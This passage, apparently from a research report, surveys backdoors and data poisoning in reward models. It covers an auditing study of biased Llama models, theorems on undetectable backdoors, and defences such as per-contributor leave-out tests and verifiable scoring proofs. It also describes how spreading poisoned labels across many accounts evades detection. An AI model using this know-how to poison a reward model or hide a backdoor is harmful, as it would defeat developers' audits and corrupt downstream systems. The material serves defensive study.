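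In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied whether audits of deliberately altered models are a good guide to audits of real ones. They gave each altered version of Llama 3.1 8B one of three medical biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, treating young patients aggressively, or prescribing low doses to Asian patients. An AI auditor then investigated 163 of these models. It started with ten answers in which the bias was active, so it had less to search for than an auditor facing an unknown trigger.

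The auditor was most successful with the race bias and least successful with the age bias. All three tools that used internals helped with race, but steering the model towards honesty made audits of the age bias less successful. The success of audits without access to internals depended heavily on whether a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (correlation 0.79). Ordinary reward models write no reasoning, although generative reward models do.

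How the researchers trained a model also affected how many clues it showed. Models with the race bias that had kept more of their medical accuracy showed more clues in both their reasoning and their activations, while models with the gender bias that had kept more of their chat ability showed fewer clues in their activations. An audit's success rate on one set of altered models is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on a reward model that someone else had poisoned.

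### Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

Theorists have proved that some backdoors would defeat any realistic inspection. In their definitions, an auditor with a practical amount of computing time must tell whether a model came from an honest process or an attacker. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if the auditor can do barely better than guessing after submitting any inputs they like and seeing the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if this remains true when the auditor can also read the model's architecture and weights.

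The main results depend on standard but unproven assumptions that certain computing problems are hard.

| Year | What the auditor can see | Models covered | What the attacker controls | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Outputs only | Any classifier | The finished model | Secure digital signatures exist |
| 2022 | Weights and training data | Two simple kinds of network with random features | The random numbers used in training | Certain lattice or graph problems are hard |
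| 2024 | Weights | Neural networks whose developers obfuscate them before release | The finished model | Secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
| 2026 | Weights | Pretrained image classifiers | The weights | Detecting a faint pattern in a few of many dimensions is hard |

Both 2022 results come from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser and colleagues. In the black-box case, an auditor without the attacker's secret key can't feasibly find even one input on which the original and the altered model differ. The two models therefore have practically the same accuracy on any test set the auditor can assemble.

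Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) construct undetectable backdoors for neural networks in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. Their construction uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. They extend the result to language models under a further assumption about hiding messages in text. The construction is theoretical, and the kind of obfuscation it needs is still impractical.

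*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) studies models closer to those in common use. Its proof compares a backdoored image classifier with the original plus random noise. An auditor who had the original could see that the weights had changed, but couldn't efficiently tell whether the change was a backdoor or harmless noise. In the paper's experiments, clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to about 8 points, more than in most of the reward-model experiments.

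None of these theorems covers a reward model poisoned only through its data. They all assume that the attacker controls the finished model, its weights or the randomness in training, and a dishonest annotator controls none of these. Goldwasser and colleagues write that backdoors made by data poisoning would probably be detectable, because known methods can find statistical traces of poisoned examples in a model's activations. Choudhary and colleagues also note that poisoning can leave such traces. But neither team proved that data poisoning is always detectable, and any traces may still be hard to find in practice.

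The theorems are more relevant to someone who publishes a finished reward model. Choosing between two responses is a form of classification, so the black-box result suggests that a publisher could hide a backdoor from any audit based on scores alone. But nobody appears to have shown this for reward models, and text is harder to alter invisibly than an image or a column of numbers.

Such a backdoor would also be of limited use for influencing a policy. To be black-box undetectable, it must almost never activate on ordinary inputs, so the attacker would also have to get specially made inputs into the policy's training, as with SUDO.

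### Trusting the source instead of searching the model

A developer can avoid much of the search by controlling where a reward model and its data come from. The most useful thing to record is who supplied each preference pair. Even an auditor who doesn't know the target can then use each contributor's data as a test set, because poisoned pairs usually contain the target.

Suppose 70 contributors each supply about 1,430 pairs, and one of them flips the labels on 400 pairs about a medicine. The developer trains a reward model without that contributor's data and then measures how well it predicts their labels. If the model correctly predicts 74% of honest labels, it will correctly predict about 61% of this contributor's, a gap of 13 points, or more than eleven standard errors. The developer could test every contributor with five training runs instead of 70 by splitting the contributors into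 five groups and leaving a different group out of each run.

The method fails if the attacker spreads the flipped labels across many accounts. With the 400 flips divided among ten accounts, accuracy on each account's labels falls by only 1.3 points, about one standard error, and honest contributors may easily differ by more than that. The method also fails when the poisoned labels look correct, which can happen in a brand attack if the response that mentions the brand is also the better one.

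Developers who distrust a downloaded reward model can train their own from a trusted base model, using data they control. This removes the publisher's influence even if no one finds the target. The *RLHFPoison* experiments showed that training a 7-billion-parameter model takes modest computing power. Trustworthy data is harder to get, and a developer who collects everything in-house will probably have much less of it than public collections contain.

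Training the suspect model further is a weaker remedy. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some of their backdoors survive it, and Choudhary and colleagues found that it worked unreliably against theirs. Methods that try to disable backdoors without finding them may do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites one, targeted latent adversarial training, that improved backdoor removal in tests where the trigger was unknown.

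A company that trains a model for a customer could in principle prove that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss this option and warn that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. Such a proof works best when the customer specifies the whole procedure and buys only computing power. It would not expose poisoned data, because a correct training run on poisoned data would still yield a valid proof.

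Cryptographic proofs can also cover a finished reward model's scores. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) designed a service in which the provider commits to a fixed set of weights and attaches a proof to each score. An auditor can check that those weights produced the score for that request without seeing the full model. In tests, the system rejected every attempt to substitute details such as the model or the request.

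Liao and colleagues explicitly do not claim to prove that the reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned. If the committed weights contain a preference for Coca-Cola, the proof will confirm that the preference was computed correctly. With the proof, a provider can't show auditors a clean model and then use a poisoned one for the customer's scores. This makes an audit more valuable if the auditor tested the committed weights.

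The prototype's proofs cover only the steps after the text has been converted into numbers. They also work only for a version of the reward model that uses rounded numbers. That version agreed with the original on between 93.5% and 99% of pairs, so auditors should test the rounded version.

For models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each proof takes 50 to 206 seconds to produce and 2 to 5 seconds to check. Producing proofs one at a time for all 26 million scores in the search for names would take at least 40 years, so spot checks are more realistic. If a provider used the wrong model for 1% of its scores, 300 randomly chosen checks would have a 95% chance of catching it. Those proofs would take 4 to 17 hours to produce. The provider would have to deliver the scores before learning which ones the customer would check.
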